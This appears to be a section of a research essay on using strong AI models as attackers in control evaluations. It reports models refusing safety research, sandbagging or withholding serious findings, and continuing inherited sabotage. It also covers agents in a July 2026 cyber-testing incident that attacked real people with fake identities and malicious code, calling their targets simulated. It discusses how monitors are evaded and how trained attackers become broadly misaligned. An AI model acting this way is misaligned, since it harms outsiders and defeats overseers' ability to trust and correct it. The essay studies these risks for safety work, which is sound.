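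### True findings can still mislead

A scheming model could also report real but minor weaknesses and withhold the serious ones. If a monitor had forty minor weaknesses and two serious ones, the model could report only the forty. The developer would confirm each one with a rerun and spend a month on repairs. Both serious weaknesses would remain, but the evaluation would look thorough because the records would list forty confirmed findings and forty fixes.

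The red team can limit this by deciding what counts as serious before the search begins. If people choose a severe harm for the model to aim for and score only attacks that achieve it, the model can't fill its report with trivial attacks.

Working attacks are also dangerous to keep, because until the developer repairs the monitor, each one is a set of instructions for defeating a safeguard in use. The red team has to store them where deployed agents can't read them and limit how many people can. If the team has trained the attacker, that model needs the same protection, because it can now produce such attacks. A developer can publish a miss rate without publishing the attacks behind it, but outsiders then can't check the number.

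### Trusting a model with one job

Since a strong model is reliable for some parts of the work and not for others, the developer doesn't have to decide whether to trust it in general. Scoped trust means trusting a model with one task, under stated checks. In a control evaluation, the division might look like this:

| Job | Can a strong untrusted model do it? | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Propose attacks | Yes | Rerun each one in a clean environment |
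| Score the attacks | No | Use fixed code that the model cannot change |
| Judge how serious a weakness is | Only as advice | People set the scale before the search |
| Declare the search complete | No | None is good enough |

The checks must cover the model's conduct during the search as well as its results, because even a model that tries hard may overstep its task. Models did so in July 2026, when they acted against real people during tests that AISI (2026) was running. Trust in the model should also lapse when the model, the monitor or the evidence changes. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests made the company less certain. A red team that gave a model the attacker's job under the earlier rating should review its checks.

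Audits can provide part of the evidence for this kind of trust. In one exercise at Anthropic, a person working with an automated auditing agent picked out all three models that were overtly committing sabotage and did not accuse either of two harmless ones. Anthropic took this to suggest that its pre-release audits would catch a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. However, three models is a small sample. An audit that caught only 37% of such models would have a 5% chance of catching all three.

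The word "overtly" also matters, because a model can withhold attacks without doing anything overt. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors with full records of research projects could not reliably tell sabotaged projects from honest ones.

### Whether models sabotage safety research

AISI has tested directly whether models do safety research faithfully, and it shared early results in November 2025. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes tests of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI company. Another model ran the simulation with Petri, inventing the users' messages and the results of the assistant's commands. All four tested models are now old,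 but the design is still useful.

The scenarios varied in four ways:

- The motive for the research could be sensitive, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves, or routine, such as improving their mathematics.
- The activity could be writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor for real user traffic, among others.
- The research could apply to the tested model itself, which Souly and colleagues call a replacement threat, or to a different model.
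- The model could work autonomously or with a user.

Every scenario gave the model chances to do the work badly on purpose. An AI grader flagged a small share of the transcripts as sabotage, but people who reviewed a sample of these judged them all to be false alarms. In most of them, the model had made a poor choice for reasons it could justify. Souly and colleagues could not completely rule out sabotage in these cases, but thought it more likely that the models had occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

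Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview frequently refused to do the work, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less. The motive for the research affected refusals the most. Removing the threat of replacement had no overall effect on them, which is some evidence that the models weren't simply protecting themselves.

The models gave several reasons for refusing. Sometimes they objected to the aim of the research, arguing for instance that a model's self-preservation was valid in some circumstances, or that models should be able to report wrongdoing. Sometimes they thought a model should not help train itself without proper human approval. They also considered some tasks too broad because the work would directly change a model in use, and they offered recommendations instead. When the Opus 4.5 preview reasoned before answering, it sometimes considered refusing, decided it was overthinking, and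 did the task.

In rare cases, the models also refused to help with AISI's own work, outside the simulations. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format text describing the scenarios, and its stated reason was that the research involved deception. In another project, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models would say they were in real use when they were being tested. Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after the researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, and the Opus 4.5 preview refused even then.

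A red team could easily overlook some of these refusals. When Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview worked autonomously, they often marked a task as complete without attempting it. Sometimes they started work after two or three automatic reminders. In a search for attacks, software that treated every task marked complete as a real attempt would record these refusals as failed attacks, and the monitor would seem more effective than it was.

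### Sabotage that another model began

AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports a later study of four newer Claude models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, and pre-release versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The models had to complete tasks autonomously in 297 scenarios. None sabotaged the research on its own initiative. The two newest almost never refused, which AISI considers an improvement.

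Kirk, Souly and colleagues add, in the full paper of the same title, that all four models sometimes completed only part of a task. They did not count this as sabotage. It could be mild sandbagging, but a careless model would also leave tasks unfinished.

Even without scheming, a count of zero doesn't rule out occasional sabotage. A model with a true sabotage rate of about 1% could still produce none in 297 independent trials, and if it ran 2,000 safety experiments a month, it would sabotage about 20 of them.

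The study also included a new test, in which the model took over a task that another model had begun to sabotage. AISI used the other model to produce realistic records of sabotage, cut them off at various points and presented them to the tested model as its own earlier work. The tested model could correct the problem, tell the user about it, or continue the sabotage.

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage | Reasoning and output disagreed, in the relevant cases |
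|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | none to measure |

The last column covers only cases where the earlier record contained reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on with it. In 65% of these, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless. This share is large, but it comes from a small number of cases, and AISI doesn't know what caused it.

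This is weaker evidence about what a model would start by itself, because few models in ordinary use will find a half-finished act of sabotage in their own history. But a long search for attacks might pass through many copies of a model, or several different models, each continuing from the last one's notes. If an early copy steered the search away from a serious weakness, a later one might continue to avoid it. A red team can reduce this risk by starting some searches without notes from earlier copies or models.

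### Models that recognise the test

These results would be more reassuring if the models had believed the scenarios were real. Souly and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, compared with 17.1% for the Opus 4.5 preview. In the later study, all four models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from records of real use when AISI asked them to. A model might not use this ability unprompted, but a scheming model would have a strong reason to.

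Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage, the best score of the four models, but Kirk and colleagues also report that it was notably more likely to remark, without prompting, that it might be in a test. Its score could mean that it is the most trustworthy of the four, or only that it was the most likely to suspect it was being tested.

In continuation tests, a model might also notice that it did not write the work presented as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues warn in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that this could undermine many kinds of safety study. Kirk and colleagues found little sign of it in their four models, so it probably didn't affect the figures in the table much.

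Better simulations help only up to a point. On ordinary coding tasks, the models in the first study could hardly distinguish AISI's simulation from real use, and the best model was right in 62% of comparisons. They did much better on the sabotage scenarios, often because the subject was so sensitive. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if the real work is equally sensitive, since a model that suspects a test in the simulation would then suspect one in real use too.

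That is encouraging for attack design, because a red team can test a model on the job it will do, with the same instructions and environment, and hide known weaknesses in some of the monitors. Every request to attack a monitor looks like a test, whether or not the team already knows the monitor's weaknesses. The model would have to guess which weaknesses were planted, which is harder than recognising that it is in a test environment.

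Simulations of this kind catch some misbehaviour. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and up to 8% when the model running the simulation tried to provoke them. Much of this came from excessive role-playing, so it doesn't show that the models had hostile aims of their own. Such tests can expose a model that misbehaves impulsively or plays along with a script, but Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that even searching hard for bad behaviour is unlikely to rule out scheming.

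### Open refusal and hidden half-effort

For a red team, a model that refuses tasks is less of a problem than one that secretly does poor work. Suppose a model doing its best would find a working attack in 40 of 100 tasks. If it openly refuses a random half of them, it finds about 20 attacks in the 50 tasks it attempts. The team still measures the correct success rate of 40% and can give the refused tasks to another model. If the model accepts all 100 tasks but secretly holds back on a random half, it again finds about 20 attacks, but the team believes that the success rate is 20% and that no tasks are left to test.

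Refusals are rarely random, so the 40% may not represent the refused tasks well, but the team can at least see which tasks those are.

An example of the difference came in June 2026, when Anthropic deliberately limited how well Claude Fable 5 could help with some AI research. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Breunig 2026, *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*). Researchers objected, and by 11 June the company had reversed the policy (Dent 2026, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*). It then sent flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and told users when it did so. According to a commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, the new arrangement wrongly flagged far more harmless requests. The commenter had a request downgraded this way and would not have noticed without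 being told, because the older model's work was good.

Because the limits were visible, evaluators could choose how to handle them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how some testers of Fable 5 tried to measure the model alone, while others included refusals and answers from the older model to reflect what a user would get. Both figures are meaningful if the report states which one it gives. Testers still had to be careful, because the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch to the older model in a separate log, and anyone who read only the answers would have missed it.

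Hidden limits also do damage after they end. In November 2026, several developers accused Claude of secretly spoiling their machine-learning projects. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude to sabotage work, and called the hidden limits in June, which had lasted two days, "a mistake". The developers' examples don't establish sabotage, since models also write bad code for ordinary reasons, but Breunig attributes much of the distrust to the June limits. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, it announced that it had held back the model's skills in certain areas of AI research, so a red team can use a different model for work in those areas.

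### Whether a model should ever decline

Some refusals of safety work are reasonable. A red team's request may look just like one from someone who wants to get past a real monitor, and a public model usually can't check who is asking. In a set of simulations at Anthropic, one of the two broad kinds of failure was harmful compliance, where a model carries out a harmful request. The models in AISI's first study also had a point when they wanted people to approve changes to their own training, as a good employee might.

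Concern for the welfare of the models being tested may also affect how a model designs an experiment. Whether AI models have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for them, is contested. Cassel and colleagues asked five models to build experiments that might be bad for the models being studied, if those models have welfare. Some refused, and others raised concerns or added unrequested protections. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, gave the subjects of rigged tasks a way to leave in 29% of cases. Cassel and colleagues saw no covert sabotage, but an added exit can change what an experiment measures, so a red team would need to know about it.

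The case against refusal is that it lets models influence research meant to keep them under control. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview objected to work on reducing self-preservation, which a developer would want to do on a model it didn't trust. Cassel and colleagues note that monitoring, modification and shutdown are possible harms to a model's welfare and also standard tools of oversight, so a model that cares about other models may have a motive to shield them from oversight. A scheming model could even refuse the tasks that would expose the worst weaknesses and give a respectable reason each time.

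Refusals also affect some researchers more than others. *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more* describes a small test of four models from 2025, two of which refused a harmless request more often when that phrase was added. Its author suspected that outside researchers were getting less helpful models than the companies' own staff. The models are out of date, but the concern still applies wherever a developer keeps less restricted versions to itself.

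A model trained never to refuse might do a task badly when it objects to it, which would be harder for the developer to notice than a refusal. AISI's studies found no clear sign of this, since refusals fell almost to zero in the newest models and no unprompted sabotage appeared. But the tests would probably have missed a model subtly holding back effort, and models only partly completed some tasks, so some doubt remains.

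Models have weaker reasons to refuse attack design than most other sensitive work. The developer knows who is asking, the attacks run in an isolated environment, and the purpose is to repair the monitor. A developer can reasonably expect its models to take part. It can still leave them free to decline openly and give the refused tasks to another model. If every strong model declines the same task, the developer should report that no strong attacker has tested that part of the monitor.

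## What happens when a model goes beyond the attack it was asked for

A model that agrees to play the attacker may also do more than the red team asked. It has a harmful goal, many chances to reach it, and a team that wants it to persist. If it can't reach the goal inside the test environment, it may start looking for ways to do so outside it. The closest real case comes from cybersecurity testing, where models are also told to attack one target and leave everything else alone.

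### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks and find a protected piece of data. This was not a control evaluation, because it didn't test whether a monitor would catch the agents.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 came from one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

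AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a skilled human attacker would. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. No agent had to break out of its sandbox. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. The conditions explain how the agents could reach real people, but not why the models behaved differently. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol, also with its filters off, took such actions in only 1 of its 35.

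The instructions contributed too. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent think it had to go out of bounds to solve the task. But agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. A red team could easily make a task seem impossible within bounds by accident, since it may ask for an attack that the monitor stops every time.

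### What the model wrote about its targets

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it had good reason to. They went back to the point just before the attack and edited the summary of the model's earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue while another program made up the results of its commands. Separately, they asked the model directly about its target.

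With about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. With 16 pieces, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25. A red team that makes thousands of attempts can't depend on a rule that the model breaks 12% of the time, though the rule might have worked better in the model's instructions than in a summary of its work.

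Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in cases where they said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for thinking its target was simulated. It noticed that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Sometimes it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was simulated. It also argued that the target must be part of the exercise because no responsible exercise would require an attack on a stranger, but this assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

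Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 clearly invalid arguments of this kind, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably isn't the cause. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect it arose because training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, though they say their evidence for this is indirect.

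Mythos 5 could state the limits of the test correctly and then go past them, so asking an attacker whether it understands those limits would be a poor way for a red team to check it.

### Models that were wrongly told they had no internet access

Anthropic found four incidents of its own by searching the records of its earlier cybersecurity tests. The instructions in these tests said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic assessed the incidents in September 2026.

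| Model | What it did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Part of a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside system | Part of a simulation, until it recognised a real company's name and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded and altered a real company's user records | Real, but included in the exercise |
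| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after failing to end its own task | Part of the exercise |

A model told it has no internet access has some reason to think that a website it can reach is fake. Anthropic at first described the incidents it had found as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It changed its mind after showing the evidence from the Mythos 5 incident, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognised about 1% of it as real during the incident. The false statement about internet access can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 reasoned in much the same way at AISI, where the access was intentional.

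Opus 4.7 went wrong for a different reason. It identified the company as real, but the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target, and the model assumed it had permission. When Anthropic replayed the incident with further evidence that the company was real, the model still interacted with the company's system 67% of the time, compared with 69% before. A notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, mostly read-only access, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A red team therefore has to state what the attacker may do instead of relying on it to infer this from the facts.

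The attacker's instructions may also need to be repeated during a run to keep the attack within bounds. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder of which systems were in bounds. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three steps since. These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a rule stated only at the start may have little influence by the end.

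Giving the model a working way to end its task can also help. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to end it, but the command didn't work. In a replay of the research model's incident, Anthropic offered a working command and promised no penalty for using it on an impossible task. The model ended the task every time within four steps of losing its original target. But an attacker that can easily quit may give up on attacks it could have made work, so a red team should at least record these runs as abandoned, not as failed attacks.

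### Why newer models behaved better

AISI and Anthropic each built simulated tests based on the incidents, and Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in both. AISI counted runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, while Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system.

| Model | AISI's test | Anthropic's test |
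|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

The gap between the columns is a reason not to read either as a rate for real use. Anthropic's measure was broader, and the AI model that ran its simulation was trying to provoke misbehaviour. The trend towards better behaviour doesn't hold for every company. In AISI's test, OpenAI's models got worse, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

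AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the July incident on 23 October 2026. For AISI, Järviniemi and colleagues write that they can't confidently credit better alignment for the newer Anthropic models' better behavior, because those models were also much more likely to suspect a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the improvement came from training or from the models knowing that they were being evaluated, which makes AISI's position sound less cautious than it is.

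Anthropic had already presented evidence for the training explanation in September. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it extra exercises, including some that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. This version averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the final model's training, partly because staff found the model more usable without them, and now thinks that was a mistake.

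This is fairly good evidence that training matters, because the two versions had the same starting point. It doesn't settle the dispute, because Anthropic scored both versions in simulations, and the same training could have both improved the model's conduct and made it more wary of tests. It is therefore safer for a red team not to relax the containment around a newer model because of a good score on these tests.

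Suspicion can also make a test exaggerate the danger, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would never do to a real person. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were made up, which makes its 32% figure hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence. In the real incidents, models wrongly called their targets simulated, and OpenAI has found models reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use.

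When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 didn't complete an attack in AISI's test, they mostly reasoned that it was harmful or out of bounds, whereas Mythos 5 mostly reasoned that something practical was in the way. A red team that uses a model like Mythos 5 is relying on practical obstacles to stop it, and a more capable model will get past more of them.

### Asking a model to attack and training it to attack

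In these incidents, the testers gave instructions to models that developers had already trained, and those instructions affected the models only during the run. A red team that trains its attacker changes the model itself, which may alter its behavior well beyond the attacks.

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave people, and it gave malicious advice. The original model gave no such answers.

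Another experiment kept the code in the training examples the same and changed only the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The misaligned answers almost disappeared. The model seems to have learned from the code and the request together, since insecure code suggests an assistant that means harm when the user wanted working code, but not when the user asked for insecure code to use in a class.

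*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), from Anthropic, found a similar spread in more realistic training. A model learned to cheat on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real models, then began to misbehave elsewhere. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, reduced the final misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still cheated almost every time it could.

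A newer model shows the same kind of spread. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 tasks that were vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, the model became willing to break out of its sandbox, attack outsiders' systems and tamper with its own scoring. A version of Opus 4.8 trained this way attacked an outside company in 38% of runs of a simplified simulation, while none of Anthropic's production models did.

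### What follows for a trained attack policy

None of these experiments trained a model to get past a monitor in a control evaluation, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. But an attack policy is trained to do harm and hide it from an overseer, which is arguably worse than training a model to write insecure code. If the harmful behavior spreads beyond the requested attack, the red team may end up with an attacker that also lies in its reports or ignores the limits of the test.

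The remedy suits attack design unusually well because the attacks are requested. The red team can truthfully state in every training example that the developer wants the attack, for this monitor and in this environment. Betley and colleagues' security class is a close parallel. However, a reduction of 75–90% still leaves some misconduct. If training without the explanation would have produced misconduct in 20% of cases, training with it would produce misconduct in 2–5%.

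The wording of the explanation probably matters. A red team could tell its attacker that harm is acceptable because nothing in the environment is real. But models used that excuse in the summer's incidents, when they were wrong about what was real. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had also used it in about 0.025% of training episodes, where the websites really were fake. Basing the permission on what the developer has authorised seems safer, because a model that has learned to check whether an attack is allowed can still get the answer right when it is mistaken about its surroundings. No published experiment has yet compared the two explanations for attack policies.

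A trained attacker also needs testing on ordinary work before it gets any tools, though good behaviour in those tests may be weak evidence of safety. Betley and colleagues trained one model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger. The model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and looked normal otherwise. An attack policy might similarly behave well until it reads an instruction to attack. The simplest precaution is to keep the attacker as a separate copy, use it for nothing else, and above all never use it as the starting point for a model the developer means to deploy.

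The more training changes the attacker, the less it resembles the agent it stands in for. A red team that wants a forecast rather than an upper limit therefore has good reason to try instructing the attacker before training it.

### Transcripts in later training data

A control evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts in which an AI agent does harm and hides it. If these transcripts get into a later model's training data, that model may learn to behave this way, as well as how to carry out the attacks.

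The usual way of preparing transcripts makes a model more likely to go beyond the attack it was asked for. Testers remove the instruction to attack, so the transcript shows an agent betraying, for no stated reason, a user who made an ordinary request. This closely resembles the data Betley and colleagues used, in which an assistant gave insecure code to unsuspecting users. The model trained on that data became harmful outside coding too. A transcript that keeps the instruction is more like their comparison case, in which users asked for insecure code for a security class and the harm did not spread.

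The danger depends on how many of these transcripts a model is trained on and on the kind of training. Betley and colleagues trained their model only on bad examples, and a few hundred transcripts mixed into a large body of ordinary text would presumably do much less harm. Training a monitor to label the transcripts as harmful also differs from training a model to imitate them. A developer can easily avoid the worst case by storing the full version of each transcript, marking it as a test, and making the stripped version only when a monitor needs to read it.

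### Isolation and network limits

Training can make an attacker less likely to exceed its role, but the attacker may still do so. As AISI concluded from its incident, evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cybersecurity tests in a sandbox with no internet access by default. The only connection should be to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. Anthropic wants limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") because a statement of fact can turn out to be false, as happened in Anthropic's incidents.

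Most control evaluations can adopt these rules more easily than hacking tests can, because their environments are already copies of a workplace. But AISI had allowed internet access because agents need tools, and an attacker without those tools may be weaker than a real one. The red team can copy common tools into the environment in advance, but it has to guess which ones the attacker will need. A sealed environment is also easier to recognise as a test.

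Agents may also need to be isolated from one another. In the July incident, one agent left public messages and working accounts for others attempting the same task, and later agents found and used them. Red teams often want their attackers to share notes, because building on earlier attempts speeds up the search. A red team can still allow this if it checks the notes, passes them along itself, and blocks every other channel between runs.

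Setting all this up takes time. After the incidents, Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A delay like that matters to a developer that releases a model every few months, and to its red team if it has only a short time to test each model.

### Live supervision

The unsanctioned behaviour in the July incident began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Once staff looked into the alert, they stopped every run within about an hour, so a supervisor watching the agents live could have prevented much of what happened. AISI is now adding such a supervisor. Anthropic's supervisor blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the run and alerts a person.

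Supervising attack tests is difficult because the supervisor must allow the assigned attack and stop any other. The filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic checked, but mainly because they block hacking in general, so they would also have ended the tests almost as soon as the models read their instructions. A more selective filter, built for coding agents, would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because its actions looked like a normal exercise. Another monitor, which reviews records after the fact, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's own reasoning that nothing was real.

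In a control evaluation, the attacker is already practising against one monitor. If the supervisor uses the same underlying model as that monitor, an attack that gets past one may get past both. The red team should build the supervisor differently and have it rely as far as possible on plain facts, such as whether the agent has contacted a forbidden address. These checks will matter more if, as AISI reports, agents' behaviour and reasoning are becoming harder to monitor.

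Live supervision can also distort the miss rate. Suppose 100 attacks would have succeeded and the monitor under test would have missed 10 of them. If the supervisor stops 20 of those runs, including 8 that the monitor would have missed, the remaining 80 contain only two misses. The measured miss rate is then 2.5% instead of 10%. This could easily happen if the most aggressive attackers are both the best at getting past the monitor and the most likely to go beyond the attack they were asked for. The red team should report how many runs the supervisor stopped and have people review what the attackers did in them.

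### Sharing the results

Transcripts of what an attacker did can help other developers, but they may also contain usable attacks and details about real people. AISI and Anthropic gave the full records of the July incident to a few researchers at each organisation and gave redacted versions to a larger group. AISI is also sharing the records with METR for an independent review.

Restrictions like these slow outside criticism, which has been valuable here. Anthropic's first account of its incidents was too favourable to its models, and it corrected this only after a longer investigation. It has since published the transcript of its Mythos 5 incident so that others can check its analysis. A red team can't safely publish working attacks until the developer has repaired the monitor. Until then, giving a reviewer like METR full access is probably the better compromise, provided the reviewer can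 publish its conclusions without the developer's approval.
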